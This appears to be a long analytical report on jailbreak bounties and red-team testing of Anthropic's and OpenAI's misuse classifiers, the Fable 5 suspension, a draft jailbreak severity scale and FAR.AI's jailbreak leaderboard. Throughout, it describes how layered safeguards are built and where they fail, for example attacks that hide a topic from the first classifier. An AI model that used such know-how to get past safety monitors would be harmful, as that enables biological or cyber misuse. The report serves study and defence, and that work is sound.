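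The intervals understate the uncertainty because discoveries are not independent. Someone who finds one method can submit variations of it, and Anthropic observed in its February 2026 risk report that many of the jailbreaks it knew about exploited overlapping weaknesses. Thirteen vulnerabilities might therefore be five or six separate problems.

The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of effort. Entrants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and sent about 114 queries an hour, which suggests some of them used scripts. An entrant who automates small variations on a bad idea increases the number of queries without making a discovery more likely. The paper excludes people whose queries the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, since they may have been using the free access for other purposes, but that filter doesn't remove unproductive attacks.

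### How Anthropic revised the rules

Anthropic also changed the bounty rules between campaigns, testing the paired filters and the exchange classifier under one set and the two later systems under another. These changes affect the ranking, but several of them fixed problems that earlier bounties had revealed.

Entrants in the earlier bounties had little reason to improve an answer once it had passed. The new rules added a bonus for a "strong pass", an answer at least 75% as detailed as one from an unguarded model. Each additional strong pass multiplied the payment by 1.05. If the bonuses compound, eight of them would raise a payment by about 48%. The paper does not explain how the bonuses fit with the campaign's maximum of $35,000. Anthropic also increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks and reduced them for attacks that got answers to fewer questions.

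Anthropic replaced four of the eight target questions and gave entrants the earlier questions with their rubrics, so that they could see what a good answer had to contain. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this improved the quality of submissions. It partly answers Adam Gleave and his co-authors' objection that entrants work towards a rubric they cannot see. Anthropic also asked entrants to document how they developed each attack and to estimate how long it took.

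Entrants no longer paid for queries with credits. Anthropic instead gave them a free model alias, partly to make it easier to take part and partly to stop people from using the credits for other work.

Some of these changes would have made the later systems look stronger than they were. When queries are free, people have less reason to avoid wasting them, and each wasted query lowers the rate. Lower pay for partial attacks gives entrants less reason to submit a jailbreak that gets six of eight questions answered, which would still be a high-risk vulnerability by the paper's definition. Other changes have the opposite effect. Sample rubrics and larger prizes should help entrants find serious weaknesses, and people who have attacked several generations of classifiers probably improve with practice.

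The 2024 questions had differed greatly in difficulty, so replacing half of them could easily have raised or lowered the number of attacks that got past five. Anthropic did not report how the old and new questions compared in difficulty.

The guarded model changed too. Cunningham and colleagues consider this unimportant for the comparison between the first two systems, because earlier research had found that the classifiers mattered more than the model behind them. Their argument is weaker for attacks that split and disguise text. A more capable model may follow complicated instructions that a weaker one would get wrong, and may lose less accuracy in the process. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had its own refusal training, which could have stopped some attacks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have answered.

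Anthropic could have avoided most of these difficulties by randomly assigning entrants to different classifiers on the same model, under the same rules and at the same time. That would have meant keeping an outdated system running and having some entrants spend their time on weaknesses that no longer mattered to customers. Successive campaigns are a sensible use of money for a company trying to improve its product, but they don't isolate how much each design helped.

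### What Anthropic put into use

Anthropic tested the final system in a "shadow deployment" from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real traffic without changing what users received. Its 0.05% refusal rate is therefore the share of traffic it would have refused. The company's post calls this trial "one month of deployment", which readers could take to mean that the system was already blocking answers for customers.

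For the other three systems, the paper reports refusal rates on production traffic but not when they ran or on which models. An earlier abstract presented the two-stage cascade as the "production-grade" system and the probes as a line of research. The final version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, instead used "production-grade" for the combination of probe and classifier.

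Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that it had changed its live classifiers repeatedly since May 2025, both to strengthen them and to cut costs. It generally runs a dedicated bounty before deploying a significant change. The report does not specify which of the four designs was in use. According to the report, the standing programme has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025, and its top reward is $45,000. The public rules issued in March 2026 offered $35,000, and Anthropic has not explained the difference.

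According to the same report, Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks it learned about from the bounty and outside testers. The fixes took longer than it had hoped, and it promised to work on making them faster. It had also given less priority to offline monitoring, one of the layers of defence it described when it released Opus 4, because the results were not "actionable enough". Anthropic is now less likely to notice when a jailbreak has got past its live classifiers, so it depends more on entrants to report it.

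Cunningham and colleagues also report that bugs in the software around the classifiers can act as jailbreaks, as one did in 2024. Anthropic now regularly sends identical test prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's clouds, and checks that all three block the same content. These checks evidently did not reveal the gap in the biological-weapons classifiers' coverage of contractors' traffic.

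Anthropic has since extended the combination of probe and classifier from biology to cybersecurity. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, reports that the cyber safeguards on Claude Opus 5 use a probe to screen all traffic and a trained language model to examine the conversations the probe flags. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

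Even with the newer filters, Anthropic has to choose between robustness and fewer refusals. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that it chose a wider safety margin for the cyber classifiers because the model is more capable, and that they will still block some harmless work. The classifiers produce fewer false alarms than those on Fable 5 did at launch, but intervene more often than those on Opus 5. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

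The biology classifiers also kept changing. Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, human entrants attacked three generations of the production version with the same eight questions. Anthropic compared their best submissions for each question and generation with the output of an automated red-teaming system. According to Anthropic, the automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

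Anthropic judged this contest itself, and said it would publish a fuller account later. Winning on each question separately is also easier than finding one method that works on all eight. Even so, the result suggests that discovery rates in the January 2026 paper were low partly because of the limits of human entrants. A person needed 30 hours to find the one high-risk vulnerability in the final system, and an automated attacker with two days might have found others.

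## OpenAI's biology bounties from July 2025

OpenAI opened its first bounty for universal jailbreaks on 17 July 2025, the day it released ChatGPT agent. It held further rounds for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and in July 2026 it turned the bounty into a permanent private programme. To win the top prize, an entrant must use a single prompt to get the model to answer every target question. OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of any round. It has disclosed much more about how UK AISI attacked the same safeguards in 2025.

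### Why OpenAI began with ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent can browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in biological and chemical capability, the level at which the Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls this a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, made the same point in a Fortune article (2025).

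OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the threshold, and the agent was only a little better. The company reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model past the threshold. This is a sensible way to apply a threshold, because a developer that compares each model only with the one before it can keep concluding that little has changed.

The evidence was mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. On a selection of virology questions, the agent did about as well as o3. OpenAI had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the agent. They thought it could substantially help people who already had laboratory experience, but they found errors that could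 set such people back by months.

### How the safeguards fit together

OpenAI expected an attacker to need the model's help for weeks or months, so it made universal jailbreaks its main concern, as Anthropic had. But its threat model covers a wider range of attackers than Anthropic's, including experts who want help with known biological threats as well as novices.

The safeguards divide biological content into three main categories. The first is weapons help with almost no legitimate use, which OpenAI trained the model to refuse. The second is detailed practical help that could serve either vaccine research or a weapon, where the model may give only general answers. The third is ordinary scientific explanation, which the model may give freely.

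Two further models check the conversation as it happens. A fast topic classifier decides whether a piece of text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning monitor, a language model that reasons before answering, decides which category the text belongs to and whether the user may see it. OpenAI runs this two-step check on users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers.

Anthropic's two-stage cascade had a similar structure, but its first classifier looked for signs of harm. OpenAI's first classifier has the easier task of detecting biology, but it also sends harmless conversations, such as those about students' biology homework, to the slower reasoning monitor. OpenAI's design shares the cascade's weakness, because an attack that hides the subject of a conversation from the first classifier never reaches the monitor.

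OpenAI published test results for both models. Recall is the share of relevant text that a filter catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Model | Tested on | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Text resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The reasoning monitor missed about one harmful example in six, and about a third of its alarms were false. It would probably do better on ordinary conversations, because the test included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. OpenAI accepted more false alarms to catch more harmful text.

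The layers block more together than any one does alone. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the agent's own training produced a safe response 87.9% of the time, so 121 out of 1,000 such prompts would get an unsafe answer. If the topic classifier caught 96% of those answers and the monitor stopped 83.8% of what it received, about 24 would reach the user. This calculation combines rates from different tests and assumes that the layers fail independently. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption because its builder looks for text that gets past every layer at once.

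The last layer is account enforcement. OpenAI scans conversations for attempts to create a biological threat, and staff review suspicious accounts with help from specialists. They can ban users, look for banned users who return under another name and, in extreme cases, contact the police. OpenAI tested this process on two days of red-teaming traffic. Every red-teamer active on those days was placed in the queue for high-risk accounts, and staff banned them. An attacker who sent fewer suspicious messages would be harder to notice.

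Reports from the bounty go to a team that fixes jailbreaks after release. The team also receives reports from social media monitoring and ordinary traffic. It checks that an attack works and that the automated systems missed it, then changes those systems or recommends retraining the model.

OpenAI acknowledged that people might discover universal jailbreaks after the agent's release. It considered the remaining risk acceptable because it expected that such jailbreaks would be hard to find, that it would ban many of the people looking for them, and that the bounty and the repair team would deal with those that became public. The bounty was thus part of OpenAI's case for releasing the agent, although testing began 12 days after the release. Anthropic's May 2025 bounty, by contrast, closed four days before the release of Claude Opus 4.

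### What earlier testers had found

Before releasing the agent, OpenAI asked 16 red-teamers with relevant doctorates to attack it. They made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed each of these or decided on review that the content was permissible, but it did not say how many it fixed. FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the agent and found three attacks that defeated some of the layers. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, so a monitoring failure could undermine the whole system. It still found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

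OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards in place, helped people with no background in biosafety. Participants took quizzes on two dangerous biological agents, using only search engines for one quiz and both search engines and ChatGPT agent for the other. The average score on the first quiz topic was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On the second, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with.

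The researchers had planned in advance to test whether the agent raised scores by more than 0.6 standard deviations, and the p-values were 0.95 and 0.99. Testing instead for a benefit smaller than 0.6 would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01, which is fairly good evidence against a large benefit, though a smaller one could have gone unnoticed. The participants also didn't have an expert's jailbreak, so the trial didn't measure how much a novice would gain from the kind of method the bounty seeks.

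OpenAI protected GPT-5 with the same topic classifier and reasoning monitor. The GPT-5 system card reprinted the agent's test results for these filters instead of reporting new ones, but OpenAI did have outsiders attack the new system. Nineteen red-teamers with doctorates in biology spent a total of about 380 hours over ten days attacking it through the API. They reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these contained information of practical use for a weapon, and that the monitor would have blocked all three.

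Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a larger test on its public platform. Participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreaks. OpenAI sorted these into six types and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI decided that its grading had wrongly counted the other two as harmful. If the 58 were a random sample, a monitor that missed 5% of such attacks would still block all of them about one time in 20. The true uncertainty is larger, because the sample was not random and the ten attacks of each type probably resemble each other.

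FAR.AI found a possible way past the whole monitoring system in 80 hours, but the attack made the answers much worse. These results suggest that GPT-5's refusals were fairly easy to defeat and that the monitor was harder to get past.

### Three rounds and a permanent programme

The first round covered only ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, and asked applicants for a 150-word plan. OpenAI combined these applicants with red-teamers it already trusted. The GPT-5 round had the same prizes and number of questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025).

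| Target | Applications | Testing | Questions | Top prize | Second prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 17 to 29 July 2025 | From 29 July 2025 | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5 | 25 August to 15 September 2025 | From 16 September 2025 | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | 23 April to 22 June 2026 | 28 April to 27 July 2026 | Five, on biology | $25,000, raised to $50,000 on 9 July | None stated |
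| GPT-5.6 (permanent programme) | Rolling, from 9 July 2026 | Continuing | Number not stated | $50,000 | None stated |

In the 2025 rounds, the top prize was for the first person to get all ten questions answered with one universal jailbreak. The second prize was for the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI could also choose to give smaller awards for partial success. It gave no closing date for either round.

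OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) halved the number of questions, dropped chemistry and listed no prize for using several prompts. A team that got all five answers by different methods could therefore receive only a discretionary award. OpenAI also limited the round to Codex Desktop, its desktop application for coding agents, without explaining why. A model's safeguards can work differently in different products, as the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms showed, so a result from Codex Desktop might not apply to ChatGPT.

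On 9 July 2026, the day it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. The increase also applied to GPT-5.5 for the last 18 days of its round. The announcement no longer limited the reward to the first universal jailbreak, so more than one person may be able to earn it. The programme had two rounds in 2025, although NDTV reported that it started with GPT-5.5.

### One prompt, a clean chat and no moderation

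OpenAI asked for "one universal jailbreaking prompt" that works "from a clean chat". It did not define a clean chat, but the term most naturally means a new conversation with no earlier messages. On that reading, an entrant could not spend 20 messages gradually persuading the model and then submit only the last one. Entrants also could not prepare the agent through ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries information between conversations, because the agent had no access to it at launch.

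This requirement favours attacks that are easy to copy. Anyone can paste a prompt into a new chat, while a long conversation may need someone skilled enough to adapt to each reply, so the requirement suits a programme concerned with novices. But it excludes attacks that escalate gradually, which some of Anthropic's entrants used in 2024, and real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to one prompt. OpenAI described the task less strictly in the agent's system card, as a series of steps that an entrant must complete with "a single jailbreak strategy".

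The GPT-5 round added the words "without prompting moderation", which presumably means that entrants must get the answers without triggering the systems that monitor the conversation. With a model like ChatGPT agent, the prompt, any calls to outside tools and the answer would all have to pass the filters. Without this condition, someone could claim the prize for a prompt that got past the model's refusals but triggered the monitor.

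It is less clear which alarms count. An entrant can see when the system blocks an answer, but may not know when it flags a conversation for human review. The condition probably applies to the finished jailbreak, since very few people could develop one without triggering any flags. It is also unclear from OpenAI's published rules whether the company suspends bans for entrants. If it does, the bounty tests the model and its filters but not the account enforcement that OpenAI relies on to stop persistent attackers.

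A prompt must succeed on every question, so the number of questions affects how hard the challenge is. Suppose a prompt has a 90% chance of getting each answer past the safeguards, and the chances are independent. It would get all ten answers 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and all five answers 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The shorter challenge is therefore easier if the questions are equally difficult, but if OpenAI kept the five hardest questions, the challenge might be almost as hard as before.

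Anthropic's rubric scores and sliding scale of payments measure partial success more carefully than OpenAI's bounties do. OpenAI has not published a pass mark or a scale for smaller awards. In 2025, an entrant whose prompt worked on nine of the ten questions was not guaranteed any payment, although that prompt could be very useful to an attacker.

OpenAI's rule identifies the most serious attacks without much argument about degrees of success, but it gives people less reason to report a jailbreak that falls slightly short. A company also needs those reports to repair its safeguards. Even if OpenAI published the number of winners, outsiders would not learn whether the other entrants had typically succeeded on one question or nine.

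### No published result

OpenAI's public announcements of the bounties do not mention any winner, partial award or fix. The July 2026 post that made the programme permanent describes the new reward and the models in scope, but not the results of the earlier rounds. Press coverage has mostly repeated the terms, as heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* did for GPT-5.5. In late November 2026, the recent publications on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page included several system cards but no bounty report.

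This silence could mean that nobody completed a challenge, or that someone did and OpenAI fixed the weakness quietly. The confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a winner could not freely announce the result.

The rule changes do not show whether anyone had won either. OpenAI might have doubled the reward because nobody had won, because somebody had won and it wanted more such reports, or because Anthropic was offering $35,000. It might have cut the number of questions because ten were too hard, or because some no longer represented the dangers it cared about.

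OpenAI has continued to change its safeguards. It described those on GPT-5.5 as its strongest to date, and it kept the safeguards from July's GPT-5.6 models for the versions it released in August. It did not credit the bounty in either statement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on Astra to make sure they no longer worked, and it attributes the model's greater robustness partly to new training. That account does not specify whether any of the old jailbreaks came from bounty entrants.

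OpenAI also tested Astra against persistent attackers, which matters in a bounty. Automated attackers adapted to the model's replies over several messages, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. A model that resists each independent attempt 99% of the time would resist all of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this measure. The tests left out the classifiers that protect the released product, so the results do not show how Astra would fare in the bounty.

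It is not clear whether entrants can now attack Astra. OpenAI said in July that the programme would cover its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onwards and that it would tell participants about changes in scope. In late October, eight weeks after Astra's release, the public page still listed GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope, though OpenAI may have added Astra privately.

Hale (2026), in *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*, reported on 3 November that OpenAI was also raising its bug bounty rewards for ordinary security flaws. There is no confirmation that the higher rewards cover jailbreaks, which OpenAI has excluded from its general bounties since 2023.

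### What UK AISI found in the same safeguards

UK AISI attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers were also looking for universal jailbreaks, but they had far more help than the published bounty rules offer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they could use helpful-only models and unreleased safeguards, read the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and see the monitor's written reasoning. OpenAI also disabled account bans and switched off individual protections so that the testers could study the others separately.

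The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would try again. By the end of the summer, they had produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

OpenAI disclosed that it had fixed faults in its products, changed how it enforced its policies and trained some classifiers further, but it did not describe the attacks. It used a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to improve the monitors and measure their progress. Some of the most useful discoveries came from testing complete products. UK AISI found configurations in which harmful material could enter or leave the system without triggering moderation, a weakness that a more accurate monitor would not have fixed.

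According to OpenAI's system cards, UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent over four rounds of testing and repair. OpenAI fixed all seven and planned to give the testers the updated system. UK AISI then found several jailbreaks that got past GPT-5's own refusals without making its answers worse. OpenAI's monitor flagged the results, but one of the jailbreaks got through every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still fixing it when it published the GPT-5 system card.

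That last finding is relevant to a central argument for releasing these models. Anthropic had relied partly on evidence that jailbreaks degrade a model's answers, and FAR.AI's attack on GPT-5 did degrade them. UK AISI's results show that a method can defeat refusal training without degrading the answers. The GPT-5 system card is less explicit about the quality of the answers from the jailbreak that also got past the monitor.

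UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. In normal use, those flags would probably get the attacker banned before they succeeded. As with Anthropic's monitoring, though, a ban is much less likely to stop someone who obtains a finished jailbreak.

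The bounties differ from UK AISI's testing partly in access. UK AISI could see why the monitor had made a mistake, which made its search more efficient than an ordinary attacker's. Bounty entrants' attempts are more realistic in that respect, and a large group of entrants might think of methods that one team would miss. But OpenAI's account of UK AISI's work gives the number of successful attacks, the kinds of repair and whether any weakness remains open without giving attackers instructions, and OpenAI could publish the same information about its bounties.

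The speed of the repairs also varied. While UK AISI was studying jailbreaks, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two conventional security flaws in ChatGPT agent. Its testers combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, which worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The work on biological jailbreaks took months of repeated testing and repair, and OpenAI released GPT-5 with at least one known way to bypass all its safeguards.

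## Jailbreaks found outside the bounties and the Fable 5 suspension

Bounty entrants never fully broke Anthropic's two-stage cascade, but experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it with automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in the paper that reports the bounty results. In June 2026, a narrow jailbreak found in outside testing led the US government to restrict Anthropic's newest models, which went offline for nearly three weeks. In July, FAR.AI published a comparison of models from four developers and estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for the weakest model would cost about $58.

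### What a specialist team can do

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about two years of testing with most of the leading developers, Xander Davies reported that his team at UK AISI had jailbroken every frontier model it had tried, though newer safeguards made this much harder. His team does this work as a job and had inside access to OpenAI's safeguards. Most bounty entrants have neither advantage and are paid only if they succeed, so many probably stop early. A bounty without a winner is therefore weak evidence about what a well-supported team would find. It is better evidence about amateurs and lone experts, the attackers that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly describe in their threat models.

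### The release and suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The two differ in their safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

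According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total on testing before launch. The testing included a bounty in which entrants spent over 1,000 hours on the safeguards. None of these groups found a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic said at launch that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

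Pliny the Liberator, who had also taken part in the February 2025 challenge, soon claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards on cyber and chemistry topics. Anthropic disputed that his posts proved a real jailbreak, and the public evidence is inconclusive, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

A different finding led to the suspension. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and the US government learned of their report. On 12 June, after a phone call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. They set a 90-minute deadline, according to Fortune (2026).

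Anthropic received an export control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time the same day. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called this the first time a government had caused the suspension of general access to a model.

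Accounts of Amazon's role differ. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) states that Amazon, Anthropic's largest outside investor, took its findings to the Commerce Department before telling Anthropic. Fortune instead describes the call to the Treasury. Amazon did not confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had tested the models (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*). A spokesman said governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions.

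### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic described the jailbreak on 12 June as narrow, saying it consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a bypass.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. By then, Anthropic had tried to reproduce the results with weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

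Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, who had criticised OpenAI's disclosure rules in 2023, to review Amazon's report. She summed up the technique as "Fix this code" and argued that Fable's value to people defending computer systems outweighed the risk, according to Fortune (2026). She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report" (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the company worried Fable would write proofs of concept, meaning code that shows a flaw is exploitable (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Security teams often use such code to understand and repair flaws.

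Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the technical argument for the order has to be inferred, partly from Anthropic's own rules. In a later post, Anthropic listed exploit development among the high-risk activities it wants Fable 5's classifiers to block until it can better identify legitimate users. Amazon's researchers had obtained an example of roughly this kind with a very simple request. The example was harmless if Anthropic's tests are right, but officials could not have known on 12 June whether the same request would work on a more dangerous flaw.

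Anthropic's reply depends on what it calls a safety margin. It sets the cyber classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A jailbreak can therefore succeed but only get answers to those probably harmless requests. Anthropic placed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in this category. The comparison with weaker models supports that view for the flaws in Amazon's report, but it cannot show what the technique would have done with other flaws.

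The company also objected to the remedy, arguing that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. That prediction is probably right, since no developer claims to resist every narrow jailbreak. Anthropic does support a government power to block unsafe releases if it follows a transparent process set by law. *Fable's Return and Fallout* made a similar complaint about unpredictable intervention, and disclosed that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, sits on Amazon's board.

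### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report, which it said blocked the specific technique in over 99% of cases. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Officials let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

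The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase, so outsiders can't weigh it against the 99%. When a request is blocked, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8. This is better than a refusal but still a loss for someone paying for the stronger model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model returned, some users found coding more restricted and some got refusals on basic biology questions.

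Anthropic later relaxed both sets of restrictions. In August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut biology-related transfers to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims a 60% reduction in false alarms on cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, which was released in September. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that lets users ask Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them.

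Amazon's researchers had mostly been finding vulnerabilities, so by September Anthropic was openly allowing much of the behaviour that had preceded the June order. This fits Anthropic's claim that the finding was mostly low-risk, though the exploit demonstration would still be forbidden.

### What a prize for universal jailbreaks leaves out

The Fable 5 case strengthens Simon Willison's objection that Anthropic's first bounty undervalued partial jailbreaks. A narrow bypass led to two models going offline and a change to the safeguards on one of them within 18 days. Anthropic's standing bounty would have paid nothing for it, because that programme covers only universal jailbreaks that get answers to biological questions, according to the Claude Help Center.

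Anthropic can argue that its criterion worked, because the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, and a programme that paid for every such finding would overwhelm its reviewers with minor reports. A bounty would probably not have changed what happened. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so its researchers hardly needed a bounty to reach the company.

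The criterion suits biology better than cybersecurity, however, because a narrow jailbreak is more useful to a hacker than to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Anthropic argues for discounting narrow jailbreaks on the assumption that the attacker is a novice working through a long, slow laboratory process. A hacker may need only one working exploit for one widely used program, and can run the code, see at once whether it works, and ask again if it doesn't.

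Since the suspension, Anthropic has opened a HackerOne programme for potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Its two announcements invite reports and do not require a jailbreak to be universal. They do not mention a reward, so the programme may be a reporting channel rather than a bounty. Anthropic is also setting up a round-the-clock team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports.

### A proposed scale for severity

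Anthropic blamed part of the confusion in June on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

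| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts work much faster |
| Breadth | The method works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Months of specialist work, or a finder who keeps it confidential | The method is public or very easy to find |

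A universal jailbreak would score highly on breadth, but breadth is only one of the scale's four axes. The scale can therefore rank a narrow jailbreak above a broad one if the narrow one is powerful, easy to use and already public. Reviewers may also raise the total score, but not lower it. They might raise it for a single very dangerous output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the method behind it is narrow or unreliable. The scale partly addresses the criticism of prizes offered only for universal jailbreaks, at least for cybersecurity.

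Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero on that axis ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before anyone else did would have been severe, but Log4Shell became public in December 2021 and every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero today.

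If Anthropic's account of Amazon's report is accurate, that finding would probably also score zero and rank as informational, even though the technique led to two models being taken off the market. The government evidently judged it differently. A shared scale could have helped Anthropic and the government see where they disagreed, but they would still have had to agree on what other models could do, and Anthropic finished its comparison only after the order.

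The scale also rates a developer's jailbreaks as less severe if another developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, because attackers then gain less from jailbreaking other models. This fairly describes the added danger, but it means the severity ratings can fall without any improvement in the developer's own safeguards, and safeguards on leading models vary a great deal.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

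In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested the leading models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. They collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them in more than 100 million possible ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand from techniques that tend to work.

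They ran these 1,500 attacks against 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so they tested the attacks in three stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. They ran the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak for that domain if it succeeded on at least 54 (75%).

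This standard is looser than the one the bounties require for a top prize. It is closer to Anthropic's threshold for a high-risk vulnerability, since six questions out of eight is also 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
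| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200, if one exists |

About 77% of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 and 46% of those on Gemini 3.1 Pro were universal in at least one domain. The attacks reuse a small number of effective techniques, so they do not represent hundreds of separate weaknesses. Random and expert-built attacks succeeded in much the same places, which suggests that the expert exploited the same weak points more efficiently rather than finding new ones.

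*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes the $58 attack on Grok as drawing harmful information "across every domain we tested". This is hard to reconcile with the technical report, where an attack needs to reach the threshold in only one domain and the expert's attacks produced no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

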